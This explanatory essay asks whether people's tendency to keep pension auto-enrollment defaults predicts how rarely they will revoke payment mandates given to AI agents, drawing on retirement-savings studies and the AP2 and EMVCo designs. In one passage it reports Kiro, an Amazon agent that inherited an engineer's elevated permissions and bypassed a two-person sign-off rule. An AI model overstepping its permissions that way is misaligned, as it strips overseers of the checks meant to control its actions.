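# Automatic-enrollment defaults in retirement saving as evidence about standing instructions to AI agents

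## Pension defaults, agent mandates and the argument that links them

Automatic enrollment places employees in a workplace retirement plan unless they opt out. The practice has spread widely over the past twenty-five years, and it has given economists one of their best-known findings about everyday money decisions: many people who start on a preset savings rate and fund still have both long afterwards, though they are free to change them. AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, have recently created a situation that looks similar. People can now give an agent a standing instruction to buy things for them, and the instruction stays in force until it expires or someone ends it. Because savers so rarely change their pension settings, one might expect that people will rarely withdraw an agent's authority to spend. How far the pension record supports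 that expectation is a separate question from what it would mean if few people withdrew the authority.

### How automatic enrollment works

Since the late 1970s, American employers have moved away from pensions that promise a set income and toward individual accounts, such as the 401(k), which employees must fund and invest themselves. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two ways of bringing a new employee into such a plan. An employee who never fills in the form saves nothing under the older opt-in system but becomes a saver under automatic enrollment.

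The employer deducts a fixed share of each paycheck, called the default contribution rate, and sends it to the plan. This rate is usually between 3 and 6 percent of pay. On a salary of $50,000, a 3 percent default comes to $1,500 a year, or about $58 from each of 26 paychecks. The plan puts the money in a default fund, which in the United States is commonly a mix of stocks and bonds that becomes less risky as retirement approaches. An employee can change the rate, pick another fund or leave the plan. All three count as opting out, so the term can be misleading because it covers employees who double their contribution rate as well as those who leave the plan.

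Many employers add a matching contribution to what their employees save. Suppose a company pays in 50 cents for every dollar the employee saves, up to 6 percent of pay. An employee who earns $50,000 and stays at 3 percent receives $750 a year from the company and misses out on another $750. At one employer that Beshears and colleagues studied, the default was for a time 3 percent, although only employees who saved 6 percent or more earned the full match. Employees always own their own contributions, but the employer's share may become theirs only after a set length of service, a condition called vesting. People who leave the job earlier forfeit some of that share.

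Auto-escalation raises an employee's contribution rate on a schedule, typically by one percentage point a year, unless the employee opts out. A worker who has done nothing may therefore be saving much more in the fourth year than in the first.

Employees can stop future contributions at any time. Getting back money already contributed is harder because the account is meant to hold it until retirement, but US rules let a plan return the first automatic contributions to an employee who asks within 90 days of the first deduction.

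By 2019, 40 percent of private-sector workers who participated in a 401(k) or similar plan were in one with automatic enrollment, and by the end of 2023, 59 percent of the plans that the investment company Vanguard administers had the feature. Congress encouraged automatic enrollment in 2006. Since 2025, the SECURE 2.0 Act of 2022 has required most new 401(k) plans to have automatic enrollment and auto-escalation. Employers with older plans may still leave it to employees to sign up. Beshears and colleagues list Italy, Lithuania, New Zealand, Poland, Turkey and the United Kingdom as countries that have made automatic enrollment compulsory for plans of this type.

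### How an agent mandate works

Banks have long carried out standing orders, but an ordinary one sends the same sum to the same payee on the same day, whereas an AI agent has discretion. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, give the example of a system that tracks the level in a household's gas tank, looks for the cheapest propane supplier and arranges the refill. They describe a shift from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay", though they judged adoption to be at an early stage as of April 2026. They also note that agents fit awkwardly with card networks and banks, which run on fixed rules, because an agent built on a language model can respond differently to the same request on two occasions.

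An agent mandate is a standing instruction that lets an agent act or spend within stated limits without asking each time. In a simple example from the trade publication Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* (2026), a customer tells an agent to keep ordering dog food when the supply runs low, but to spend no more than $80 a month.

Google created the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, a public specification for turning such a sentence into something that shops and banks can check. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, now develops it. In version 0.2, as described in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the agent first drafts the mandate and repeats back to the dog's owner what it understands her to want. A separate screen, the "trusted surface", then shows her the draft. This screen must run on predictable code, without a language model. She approves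 the draft with a fingerprint or something similar, which produces a cryptographic signature. The signature may come from a credential she holds, or the company that provides the agent may sign with its own key once the screen has collected her consent. Either way, the signed mandate contains the agent's public key, so that only this agent can use it.

She approves two documents. The Checkout Mandate goes to merchants and can list the acceptable products and shops. The Payment Mandate goes to the businesses that handle the card and can limit the payee, the card, the size of each payment, dates and frequency. Both are "open" at this stage because no particular purchase exists yet.

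Eighty dollars a month turns out to be slightly tricky to write down. The Payment Mandate has a field called "budget", but it caps total spending over the mandate's whole life, so entering $80 there would feed the dog for about a month. The nearest fit is a monthly recurrence with an $80 ceiling on each payment. That is stricter than what the owner said, since two $35 orders in the same month would respect her words and break the recurrence rule. A different design would give the agent an $80 budget, let it order on demand, and have the mandate expire after a month, with a fresh signature for the next one. The two versions treat the owner's silence in opposite ways. Under the first, if she does nothing the food keeps coming; under the second it stops. (The checkout side is less ready for repeat buying. Its rule for product lists does not allow one mandate to cover an order split across several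 checkouts, and the developers have left that for later because of the risk of duplicate orders.)

Once the mandate is in place, the agent works without the owner. It judges when the bag is nearly empty and chooses among the listed products and shops. When it finds an order, the merchant signs the contents of the cart, and the agent signs a "closed" version of each mandate that ties it to this one purchase. The card side and the merchant then check the whole chain, limit by limit, before any money moves, and would reject an $85 order. If a merchant cannot tell whether an order fits, it can require the owner to return and confirm it. AP2's designers assume that they cannot prevent attackers from manipulating agents, so they rely on these checks to limit the damage.

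A bad choice within the agent's limits still passes every check, though. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing on US rules from the law firm Goodwin, gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight that meets all the customer's criteria but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. No instruction covers every contingency, so the agent fills the gaps.

### How a mandate ends

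A mandate ends most simply by expiring. AP2's developers recommend the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task, and in their worked example, buying a pair of sneakers, the mandates last one hour. The recommendation gives little help with an ongoing task such as feeding a dog, which has no end point. The expiry field is also optional.

Otherwise the owner has to act. Canceling one bag is an override, which stops, reverses or changes a single action and leaves the mandate in force. Ending the mandate itself is revocation. The protocol is careful about how authority begins but defines no revocation procedure. It recommends but does not require that the agent offer some way to manage active mandates, and the developers add that time limits and notifications matter for keeping users in control.

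Under US law, as the law firm Goodwin describes it, a customer who gives payment credentials to an agent is generally liable to the bank for what the agent does with them, even if the customer didn't intend it. The exceptions are when the bank has been notified that the customer revoked the agent's authority, or has breached its own security procedures. Customers have somewhat more room to dispute credit card purchases. A customer who tells only the agent to stop may therefore still be liable for its later transactions. Goodwin advises providers to make it easy to revoke an agent's authority and to put the revocation into effect before the next transaction.

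The card industry has begun work on a shared record that could help. On September 1, 2026, EMVCo, the technical body jointly owned by American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa, released a draft framework for card payments by agents. Its central feature is a set of "Intent Services" through which merchants, banks and others could register, look up and manage what a consumer has authorized before, during and after a purchase. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a shopper who allows an agent to spend $300 a month on groceries. Three purchases fit within the limit, and a fourth exceeds it. The card is still valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong, so checking the card and the merchant would not expose the breach. A shared record of the mandate's status could, and it could also show whether the permission was still active.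 Comments on the draft closed on September 30, and PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) still described the framework as under development two days later. The draft did not require anyone to adopt it.

### The argument from pensions to agents

With both mechanisms on the table, the argument that connects them is short.

1. People mostly keep the financial settings that others carry out on their behalf.
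2. An agent mandate is a financial setting of this kind.
3. Therefore people will seldom revoke agent mandates.

The comparison has partial precedents. *Default Security Paradigms for AI Agents* (Ou, 2026) discusses whether an agent's permissions should start open or closed, and cites a retirement plan in which participation rose from 37 to 85 percent after a switch from opt-in to opt-out. That discussion does not cover how long people keep the setting they start with. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) also uses the retirement default and notes that some people stay in a plan because they never look at the paperwork, but its subject is AI systems that steer their users' judgments. No published work seems to use the persistence of pension settings to predict that people will rarely revoke an agent's mandate. The three steps above are a reconstruction of reasoning that the comparison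 invites.

The first premise covers financial settings in general, but its evidence comes from retirement accounts. At the large company in the earliest of these studies, nearly two-thirds of automatically enrolled workers had changed nothing when researchers looked, after 3 to 15 months on the job. The legal scholar Lauren Willis objected to a similar generalization well before anyone was delegating purchases to AI. Policymakers had copied the retirement model into areas such as overdraft coverage on checking accounts, but according to the summary of her paper in The Living Library's *When Nudges Fail*, people did not always stick with those defaults.

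The word "setting" in the second premise is a problem because it covers two cases that differ. The enrolled employee did nothing, while the dog's owner gave an instruction and confirmed it with her fingerprint. A payroll deduction also repeats a known rule, whereas the agent makes a new choice with each order. Whether these differences matter depends on why savers keep the default. If they keep it because changing a pension is a nuisance, a mandate with a one-tap cancel button might not last nearly as long. If they keep it because they never think about the account, a heavy parcel at the front door every month is the sort of reminder that pension savers don't get.

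"Seldom" in the conclusion also needs a number and a time span. Suppose that each month 2 percent of the owners whose mandates are still running revoke them, which most people would call rare. If that rate held steady, the share of mandates still unrevoked after *n* months would be 0.98 to the power *n*, or 78 percent after one year and 48 percent after three. A monthly rate that seems low can therefore mean that most owners revoke within three years. Expiry makes revocations harder to interpret, because an owner has little reason to revoke a mandate that lapses every month. Overrides do too, because an owner who cancels every other bag is regularly correcting the agent without revoking its mandate.

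### Prediction and interpretation

If revocations are as rare as forecast, only some of the owners who keep their mandates may be satisfied, though providers of agents would be pleased to read the low number as satisfaction. One owner receives dog food at a fair price and has no reason to interfere. Another owner's dog changed diet in the spring, and she keeps meaning to deal with the bags piling up in her garage. A third deleted the app and believes the arrangement is over, but the mandate is still live. None of the three has revoked anything, and a provider's records could show the same steady run of orders for each.

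Schrage (2026), in *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, finds the same ambiguity in offices. A finance chief who changes one of an agent's seventeen recommendations defers to the agent about 94 percent of the time. This easily computed rate doesn't distinguish an expert who trusts a well-tuned agent from someone who has "quietly clocked out".

The lost-control reading has the least precedent in pensions, where the employee's money keeps going into one account. An agent's authority can spread, and people can hardly revoke authority they do not know it has. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies ways in which people's dealings with agents go wrong, including when permissions granted for one purpose gradually extend to broader activities. One of its cases is Kiro, an Amazon agent that inherited an engineer's elevated permissions and so bypassed a rule that two people must sign off.

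The prediction and the interpretation therefore need different evidence. A log of revocations, kept for long enough and compared with the total number of mandates, would show whether revocations are rare. To learn why, a provider would need evidence from outside the log. It could, for instance, ask owners to state again whether they want the arrangement, with no default to fall back on. Economists call this active choice, and employers have already tried it with retirement plans.

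## How long savers keep the default rate and fund

Most newly enrolled savers start with both the default contribution rate and the default fund. After three years, somewhat fewer than half still have both. Those who have changed something seldom leave the plan, and mostly save more or invest differently. The best evidence comes from a handful of American employers whose records economists have studied since the late 1990s.

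### One company before and after April 1998

Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large health care and insurance company that changed its 401(k) plan on April 1, 1998. Until then, employees had to wait a year to join, and then fill in a form or call the plan's record keeper to choose a contribution rate and funds. From that date, everyone could contribute at once, and the company automatically enrolled each new hire at 3 percent of pay, all of it invested in a money market fund, which holds safe short-term debt and usually earns little. The rest of the plan stayed the same. Employees could save up to 15 percent of pay and choose among nine funds, and after a year of service the company matched half of the first 6 percent of pay they saved.

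Madrian and Shea compared employees hired in three consecutive years. Those hired between April 1996 and March 1997 had completed the one-year wait required under the old rules. The 1997–98 hires became eligible on the day the rules changed, most of them before completing a year, but still had to sign up. Only the 1998–99 hires, about 5,800 people, were enrolled automatically. After 3 to 15 months on the job, 86 percent of the 1998–99 hires were in the plan, compared with 37 percent of the 1997–98 hires at the same stage.

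The company dropped its waiting period on the same day, but earlier eligibility does not seem to explain any of that gap. After 15 to 27 months of service, participation was 49 percent among both the 1996–97 hires and the 1997–98 hires, who had been allowed to join sooner. Automatic enrollment made the most difference to low-paid employees. Participation rose from 13 to 80 percent among those earning under $20,000 and from 68 to 94 percent among those earning $80,000 or more.

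Of the 1998–99 hires, 61 percent (71 percent of those in the plan) were saving exactly 3 percent and putting all of it in the money market fund. Only about 1 percent of earlier hires had picked this combination, and Madrian and Shea concluded that nearly all of the 61 percent reflected inertia. Pay mattered here too. Among new hires earning under $20,000, 71 percent had both defaults, compared with 29 percent of those earning between $70,000 and $79,000.

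The default also drew in people who would probably have saved at another rate. Madrian and Shea estimated how many by assuming that every extra participant contributed 3 percent and that everyone else chose as the 1997–98 hires had. On that assumption, 53 percent of the new hires would have been at 3 percent, but 65 percent were. About 12 in every 100 employees had therefore apparently ended up at 3 percent when they would otherwise have joined at a different rate, usually a higher one.

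Many participants moved away from the defaults fairly quickly. Among those who had just started, 92 percent had the default rate and fund, compared with 57 percent of those with 15 months of service. These figures compare people who joined in different months, all observed in June 1999, and don't follow the same individuals over time. The number who changed their settings did not visibly jump when the company match began after a year. By contrast, about 15 percent of new hires opted out of the plan in their first month, and participation then stayed at around 85 percent.

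Some savers changed one default but kept the other. Among new hires who had changed at least one default, 31 percent still had all their contributions going into the money market fund, roughly five times the share among earlier hires.

### Three companies over two to four years

In *For Better or for Worse* (2004), Choi, Laibson and colleagues followed the health company for another year and added two employers. An office equipment company had a 2 percent default rate and four years of data. A food company had a 3 percent default rate and three years of data, though the researchers could use only employees who were at least 40 when they joined. Both companies used a stable value fund, another conservative investment, as the default. Across the three companies, 65 to 87 percent of new participants had both the default rate and the default fund. That share fell to between 40 and 54 percent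 after two years. After three years, it was about 45 percent at the two companies that had data for that long.

How quickly participants left the defaults varied widely by company. At the health company, 39 percent still had both the default rate and the default fund after 27 months. At the office equipment company, that share took four years to fall to 38 percent, and at the food company it was still 50 percent after three years. Participants generally left the default fund more slowly than the default rate.

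The clearest data on what people did when they left the default rate come from the health company. The table below uses Choi and colleagues' figures and counts all eligible employees, including those not in the plan. The last column gives the share saving more than 3 percent among people who joined the company before automatic enrollment and so had to sign up.

| Months since hire | Not in plan | Below 3% | At 3% | Above 3% | Above 3%, earlier hires |
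|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | 13.5% | 1.2% | 71.8% | 13.6% | 24.5% |
| 12–17 | 12.7% | 1.6% | 54.9% | 30.8% | 29.8% |
| 24–26 | 12.1% | 1.4% | 41.4% | 45.0% | 43.6% |

Nearly all the changes in contribution rates were increases. In the first few months, automatically enrolled employees were much less likely than earlier hires to be saving more than 3 percent, but the gap had closed by the second year. Choi and colleagues infer that most of the people still at 3 percent by then would not have been in the plan under the old system. The default's effect lasted longer at the office equipment company, where after nearly four years 44 percent of automatically enrolled employees were saving more than the 2 percent default, compared with 53 percent of earlier hires.

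The "not in plan" column may be the most relevant one for forecasting how often owners will revoke agent mandates, because leaving the plan stops future contributions, whereas changing the rate only amends the arrangement. The share of people not in the plan hardly changes in two years. This is a net figure, so late joiners can offset people who leave, but there is no sign of a steady stream of departures. The 45 percent who had raised their rate made an active choice, but they would still count as having kept the arrangement.

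### Other employers

Two of those three companies began automatic enrollment in 1998 and the third in 1997, when few employers had it. Reuter (2024) points out in *Plan Design and Participant Behavior in Defined Contribution Retirement Plans* that these firms were keen to experiment with plan design, and that employers with 401(k) plans tend to offer relatively good pay and stable jobs. The three companies' workers might therefore not be typical. But Reuter adds that later research has found similar effects in a wide variety of plans.

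Reuter is referring to a review by Beshears, Guo and colleagues (2023) in *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate*. They searched about 1,600 articles and found 13 that studied automatic enrollment in real workplaces, including those of US Army civilian staff and a mobile phone operator in Afghanistan. After periods of up to five years, 22 to 72 percent of employees were still contributing at the default rate. After periods of up to four years, 26 to 89 percent of participants had all their savings in the default fund.

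The two ends of each range come from different employers, so neither range shows a change over time. For the default rate, the 72 percent comes from the health company's employees after 3 to 5 months there, and the 22 percent comes from federal civilian workers after 41 to 52 months. In the federal plan, only 40 percent were at the default rate even in the first few months. For the default fund, the 89 percent comes from the health company's newest participants, and the 26 percent comes from a chemicals company after 15 to 24 months.

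A fairer comparison uses groups whose length of service includes the one-year mark. In six such groups, all with a 3 percent default, the share at the default rate ranged from 33 to 71 percent. These shares are still not strictly comparable, because some studies count all employees and others count only those in the plan. Counting only those in the plan makes the share at the default look larger. At the British firm that is the paper's main subject, where the default was 12 percent, only a quarter were still at the default after a year.

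### Sweden's national plan

In 2000 Sweden launched the Premium Pension Plan, a part of its social security system in which people can choose their own investments. The savings of those who don't choose go into a default fund. For *When Nudges Are Forever* (2018), Cronqvist, Thaler and Yu used records of all 7.3 million savers' initial choices and later fund changes up to 2016. They concluded that the effects of the plan's design "seem to last nearly two decades, if not forever."

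Sixteen years of records can't establish the last three words, but no American study comes close to this one in length or coverage. Because the plan is national, savers also stay in the data when they change employers. However, the finding concerns investments and doesn't show whether people keep a default contribution rate. It also describes the population as a whole, and such an effect can last even while a fair number of individuals change their investments.

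Savers who pick their own investments don't change them often either. Reuter describes a study of teachers' and academics' retirement accounts from the 1980s, well before automatic enrollment became common. Among people who had been in the plan for at least 12 years, fewer than 2.5 percent changed how they split their contributions in any given year. In one large company's 401(k) plan between 1994 and 1998, 88 percent of accounts had no trades in a year. The owner of an agent mandate is more like these savers than like an automatically enrolled employee, because she made a choice at the start. These figures suggest that choosing a setting doesn't make people revisit it often.

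### American plans in 2025

The plans have changed since the early studies. Vanguard's *How America Saves*, published in June 2026, covers 4.6 million accounts. Among its plans with automatic enrollment, 32 percent still start people at 3 percent of pay, but 31 percent now start them at 6 percent or more. The money market default has almost disappeared, and 98 percent of these plans now default to a target-date fund, which becomes less risky as retirement approaches.

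Auto-escalation, which 71 percent of these plans apply to automatically enrolled employees, makes it harder to tell who has kept the default. An employee who starts at 4 percent and does nothing may be contributing 7 percent by her fourth year. A researcher who counted only people still at 4 percent would wrongly record her as having left the default.

Vanguard's figures for 2025 separate the two kinds of change, at least roughly:

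- 45 percent of participants had no change in their chosen contribution rate.
- 31 percent had an automatic increase.
- 14 percent raised the rate themselves.
- 8 percent lowered it.
- 2 percent stopped contributing.

About three-quarters of participants, then, took no action on their rate that year. The share is approximate because some of the 31 percent will have signed up for the increases. The figures also cover all participants, including those who joined voluntarily and those who had left the default years before. They therefore describe how often savers act in an ordinary year and don't measure the share of newly enrolled people who keep the default.

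Savers change their investments far less than their contribution rate. In 2025, 61 percent of Vanguard's participants had their whole account in a single target-date fund, up from 2 percent in 2005. Only 1 percent of these investors made any trade during the year. They stayed put much more than the savers Madrian and Shea studied, whose default was a money market fund, but the two products differ. A target-date fund adjusts its own mix of investments, so its holders have less reason to intervene, and some chose it deliberately.

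Automatic enrollment still has the effect on participation that Madrian and Shea measured in 1999. Banerjee and Weker, writing for the asset manager T. Rowe Price, report that in 2025 participation on its platform was 85 percent in plans with automatic enrollment and 46 percent in plans without it. Vanguard estimates 94 and 64 percent for the same year.

### Persistence or erosion

Whether savers "stick with" the defaults or "drift away" from them depends partly on the unit of time. Take 76 percent, the midpoint of the starting range at Choi and colleagues' three companies, and 45 percent, their figure after three years. If the same fraction *m* of the remaining savers leaves the defaults each month, then

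76 × (1 − *m*)^36 = 45

and *m* = 1 − (45/76)^(1/36), which is 0.0145, or roughly 1.5 percent a month.

Small monthly departures from the defaults add up, as they do with a low monthly revocation rate. Of every 200 savers who have both the default rate and the default fund, about 197 will still have both a month later. After a year 84 percent will, which most people would call persistence. After three years 59 percent will, and after about four years half will have changed at least one default.

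The same arithmetic shows that the federal figure in the review is low because fewer workers were at the default rate to begin with, not because they left it especially fast. The share of federal workers at the default rate fell from 40 percent in the first months of service to 22 percent in the fourth year, a loss of about 1.3 percent of the remaining group each month. The equivalent monthly loss was about 2.6 percent at the health company and about 0.9 percent at the office equipment company.

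Long-run forecasts depend heavily on the assumption that savers leave the defaults at a constant monthly rate. Suppose that 76 of 100 participants start with both defaults, that 40 of the 76 never change their settings, and that the other 36 leave the defaults at 5 percent a month. After three years about 46 people still have both defaults, almost exactly what the constant rate gives. After ten years 40 still have both, compared with 13 under the constant rate.

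Cronqvist and colleagues describe the same two alternatives in *When Nudges Are Forever*, a summary of their Swedish research on Oxford Law Blogs. People may accept a default out of laziness or procrastination and make a proper choice later, so the default has only a temporary effect. Or the effect may last for decades. Three years of data are too few to show which is right. The American figures seem to flatten, from 40–54 percent after two years to about 45 percent after three, as they would if a core of savers never moved. But the health company, where savers left fastest, has no third-year figure, which may explain some of the flattening.

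Sweden provides better evidence that some savers keep the default long term. If people left at a constant 1.5 percent a month, only about 6 percent of those who began with a default would still have it after sixteen years. The default's effects would then be very unlikely to look permanent, as they did in Sweden. The Swedish plan differs from a 401(k) in many ways, so this is a reason to doubt that the rate is constant, but not a way to estimate the true rate.

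### People who change jobs and people who chose the default

The American studies track people only while they work for one employer, so every figure for the third or fourth year describes those who stayed, who may differ from those who left. Choi and colleagues found a small example of this at the office equipment company, where the share of employees who had ever been in the plan rose from 92 percent in the fifth month to almost 98 percent in the third year. Some of the rise came from late joiners, but some occurred because people who had refused to take part were slightly more likely to leave the company. Nobody knows the size or direction of the equivalent distortion for the default rate and fund.

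Changing jobs also ends the setting. "You change companies, now you're back at square one," Choi told InvestmentNews in *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find*. His example is a 45-year-old whose new employer enrolls her at 3 percent, which is probably far too little at her age. Even if she never changes a pension setting herself, she could go her whole career without keeping one for more than a few years.

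Some people at the default would have chosen it anyway. This makes little difference for the health company's combination of rate and fund, which about 1 percent of earlier hires had picked. It matters more for a single setting, such as the rate alone. At the office equipment company, 12 percent of earlier hires had chosen a 2 percent rate after 24 to 29 months, compared with 53 percent of automatically enrolled employees who were at that rate. If the same 12 percent would have chosen it under either system, they make up more than a fifth of the people who appear to be stuck there.

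In a snapshot, an employee who tried 6 percent for a few months and went back to 3 percent also looks like someone who never moved. Beshears and colleagues had monthly records for each saver at the British firm, so they could identify such people, and they found very few. Even monthly records can't identify an employee who reads all the options and decides that 3 percent suits her, because she makes no change.

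## Why savers stay: switching costs, delay, inattention and implied advice

Economists have proposed four main explanations for why savers keep a pension default. Changing it may take more effort than the change is worth. Savers may intend to change it but keep putting it off. They may never think about the account, or they may assume that their company chose the default because it suits employees. Each explanation would keep many savers at the default, so researchers can't distinguish them using persistence figures alone. But the explanations differ in which savers they predict will leave the default and when.

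### The threshold rule

In the simplest account, staying is a reasonable way to save effort. A saver changes her setting when the gain she expects from the change exceeds the switching cost, *k*, which expresses the money, time and mental effort of changing as one sum of money. If the wrong setting costs her *L* dollars a month and she expects to keep the account for *N* more months, then, leaving interest aside, she changes it when

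*N* × *L* > *k*

Suppose *k* is $250. A saver who expects to stay with her employer for one more year will act if the wrong setting costs her more than about $21 a month. If she expects to stay for three years, the threshold is about $7 a month.

The rule predicts that people will keep the default if it is close to their preferred rate and switch if it is very different. It also predicts that employees who expect to change jobs soon will not switch, and that more people will switch when the stakes are higher.

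The evidence on stakes only weakly supports the rule. In *The Impact of Employer Matching on Savings Plan Participation Under Automatic Enrollment*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2007) estimated that if an employer with a typical match (50 cents per dollar, up to 6 percent of pay) stopped matching, participation six months after employees became eligible would be 5 to 11 percentage points lower. The rule predicts a drop, since a plan without a match is worth less. But the match is worth $750 a year to someone who earns $50,000 and saves 3 percent, and most people would apparently stay in the plan without it. That fits the rule only if most of them would gain less than *k* by leaving, which is possible because the money they contribute remains theirs.

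### Putting it off

The calculation changes for a saver with present bias who gives everything after today a weight of 0.7 and faces the same $250 cost. Each month she compares changing the setting today with changing it next month. Ordinary discounting over one month is small enough to ignore.

If she acts today, she bears the full $250. If she acts next month, the effort lies in the future and feels like 0.7 × $250, or $175. Waiting also costs her one more month in the wrong setting. When that loss will reach her only in retirement, she gives it a weight of 0.7 as well, and so she waits if

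175 + 0.7*L* < 250, which means *L* < $107

When she feels the loss at once, for example as less spending money this month, it counts in full. She then waits if

175 + *L* < 250, which means *L* < $75

With β as the weight on the future, the two thresholds are *k*(1 − β)/β and *k*(1 − β).

Next month the comparison is the same, so she waits again, and she keeps waiting as long as she believes she will act the month after. For a saver without present bias, β is 1 and both thresholds are zero. She never gains by delaying a worthwhile change, so she either makes it today or decides it isn't worth $250.

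The thresholds are high compared with what many savers stand to lose. An employee on $50,000 who stays at 3 percent misses half of the typical match, or $62.50 a month, though her real loss is somewhat smaller because she would have to save more of her own pay to get it. She would recover the $250 in four months, so without present bias she would act immediately. With a weight of 0.7, she could keep putting off a call to the plan administrator for three years and forgo $2,250.

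This result depends on her mistaken belief that she will be keener to act next month. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, the economists who developed this model of procrastination, call such a person naive. A sophisticated saver has the same bias but knows that she will be no keener next month. She compares acting today with acting on the date when she really would, and accepts a delay only if the total loss is below $107. At $62.50 a month, she would delay by one month at most.

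Both thresholds are proportional to *k*. If the change took $10 worth of effort, the naive saver would postpone it only while the monthly loss was below $4.29 or, for a loss felt at once, $3. Making switching easier therefore helps her far more than it helps someone without present bias, who would have made any change worth more than $250 even without the reduction in effort.

### Choukhmane's estimate of the cost

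The $250 figure comes from *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025), which covers more than 100 US retirement plans and a representative panel of British workers. After 12 months, automatic enrollment had raised participation and contributions about as much as earlier studies had found. By 36 months the gains had shrunk and the average increase in savings was modest, though savings were still noticeably more equal than under the opt-in system.

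Much of the shrinkage came from employees who had not been automatically enrolled. Choukhmane (2019), in an earlier draft of *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, compared people hired in the year before and the year after 34 companies introduced automatic enrollment at 3 percent. At the end of their first year, the median employee in the earlier group had contributed nothing, while the median in the later group had contributed about 3 percent of a year's salary. By the end of the third year, the two medians were about the same. The automatically enrolled group kept its lead only toward the bottom of the distribution, at the 25th percentile.

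In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) found the same catch-up in separate data from nine companies. Employees who had to sign up raised their contribution rates faster than those who were automatically enrolled.

To estimate a switching cost from such records, Choukhmane built a model of a working life. Simulated workers earn uncertain wages, change and lose jobs, borrow, pay tax and save, and each change to their contribution rate costs them *k*. Workers hired just before and just after the policy change have the same incentives, so without a switching cost they should make the same choices. But employees in the later group were 70 percentage points more likely to contribute exactly 3 percent in their first year. The size of that gap and how quickly it faded over four years determine the estimate of *k*. The draft's estimate was $254. Choukhmane's *Online Appendix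 for Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* gives the published estimate as $235, with a standard error of $31.

The model gives every worker the same $250 cost but still reproduces much of the difference between groups. In the draft's data, the lowest-paid participants were about 40 percentage points more likely than the highest-paid to be at the default rate, and people in their twenties were about 20 points more likely than those near retirement. A fixed cost is a larger share of a small paycheck, and a young worker has decades to make up for a year of low saving. When Choukhmane instead made the cost a fixed percentage of pay, the model matched the income pattern less well.

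The estimate depends on the assumptions. It rises to between $370 and $385 if the simulated workers are made less patient or less willing to shift spending between years, but the model then fits the data less well. For higher earners at companies with a 6 percent default, the estimate is $289 where the employer matches half of contributions and $99 where it matches them in full. The method probably supports no more precision than "a few hundred dollars or less."

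The British panel allows a different check because it follows people from job to job. Britain required large employers to enroll their workers several years before small ones. In the appendix, Choukhmane compares people who joined the same employer in the same year, when it did not yet have to enroll anyone. Those whose previous employer had been subject to the requirement were 13 percentage points less likely to participate in the new plan. Choukhmane attributes this to their having already saved more, which left them with less need to save. Part of the gap may instead arise because workers used to automatic enrollment expected the new employer to sign them up soon. The gap does appear larger at employers that were due to start enrolling workers within a year, although that estimate is imprecise. Either way, the result is evidence against the idea that people stay in plans because automatic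 enrollment has given them a habit of saving.

### Why $250 rather than $2,000

Earlier estimates were far higher. *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2015) estimated an average cost of around $2,000, or $3,200 among the 60 percent of workers with any cost at all, according to Choukhmane's draft. Because few people would pay $2,000 to avoid a phone call, figures of that size led many economists to doubt that effort alone could explain the default effect.

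Catching up explains a good part of the difference. Suppose two employees each earn $50,000 at a company with the typical match. The first is automatically enrolled at 3 percent and stays there for two years. She contributes $3,000 and receives $1,500 from the company. The second has to sign up, does nothing for a year, and then contributes 6 percent for a year. He also ends up with $3,000 of his own money and $1,500 of the company's. A researcher who looks only at the first year sees him forgo $750 in matching money and concludes that avoiding the sign-up must have been worth more than that to him. Over two years, he has lost little except some investment growth.

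Vesting rules make early saving even less valuable. In the plans that Choukhmane used for the estimate, employees owned on average 44 percent of the company's contributions at the start and 73 percent after two years. A new hire who might leave soon therefore gives up less than the full match by waiting. Choi and colleagues conclude that slow vesting, frequent job changes, money that workers can't easily withdraw and a $250 cost together keep new hires from signing up quickly and automatically enrolled workers from opting out.

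Choukhmane tested the explanation in the draft by removing one feature of the model at a time and re-estimating the cost using only first-year data.

| Version of the model | Estimated switching cost |
|---|---|
| Baseline | $226 |
| Workers can set their rate only when they start a job | $752 |
| Unemployed workers can withdraw savings without penalty | $607 |
| Workers face no uncertainty about income | $322 |

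When workers can't change their rate later in the job, the estimate more than triples. If they can withdraw savings freely, the match is close to free money, and only a large cost can explain passing it up. But no single change brings the estimate near $2,000, so the catch-up explains a large part of the gap but not all of it.

A naive saver could also lead a researcher to overestimate switching costs. The employee forgoes $2,250 over three years because she keeps postponing a $250 task, but a researcher who assumes she has no present bias would infer that her switching cost is above $2,250.

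Choukhmane's $250 estimate has the opposite problem. It includes any procrastination in the data, because the baseline model has no present bias. Choukhmane says in the appendix that the records can't separate procrastination from switching costs. Strictly speaking, then, combining $250 with a weight of 0.7 counts some of the delay twice. When Choukhmane assumed naive present bias with a weight of 0.5, the estimated cost fell to $179. Those two values give thresholds of $179 a month for losses that fall in retirement and about $90 a month for losses felt immediately, so a smaller cost does not rule out long delays. But this version of the model was worse at explaining how staying at the default varies by age and income.

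### A test against loss aversion and anchoring

Loss aversion and anchoring could also keep savers at the default, even if switching took no effort. Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. An employee enrolled at 3 percent may think of the other 97 percent of her pay as her own, and feel any further contribution as a loss. Anchoring is the tendency to judge an amount by reference to a number one has just seen, which can make 3 percent seem about right.

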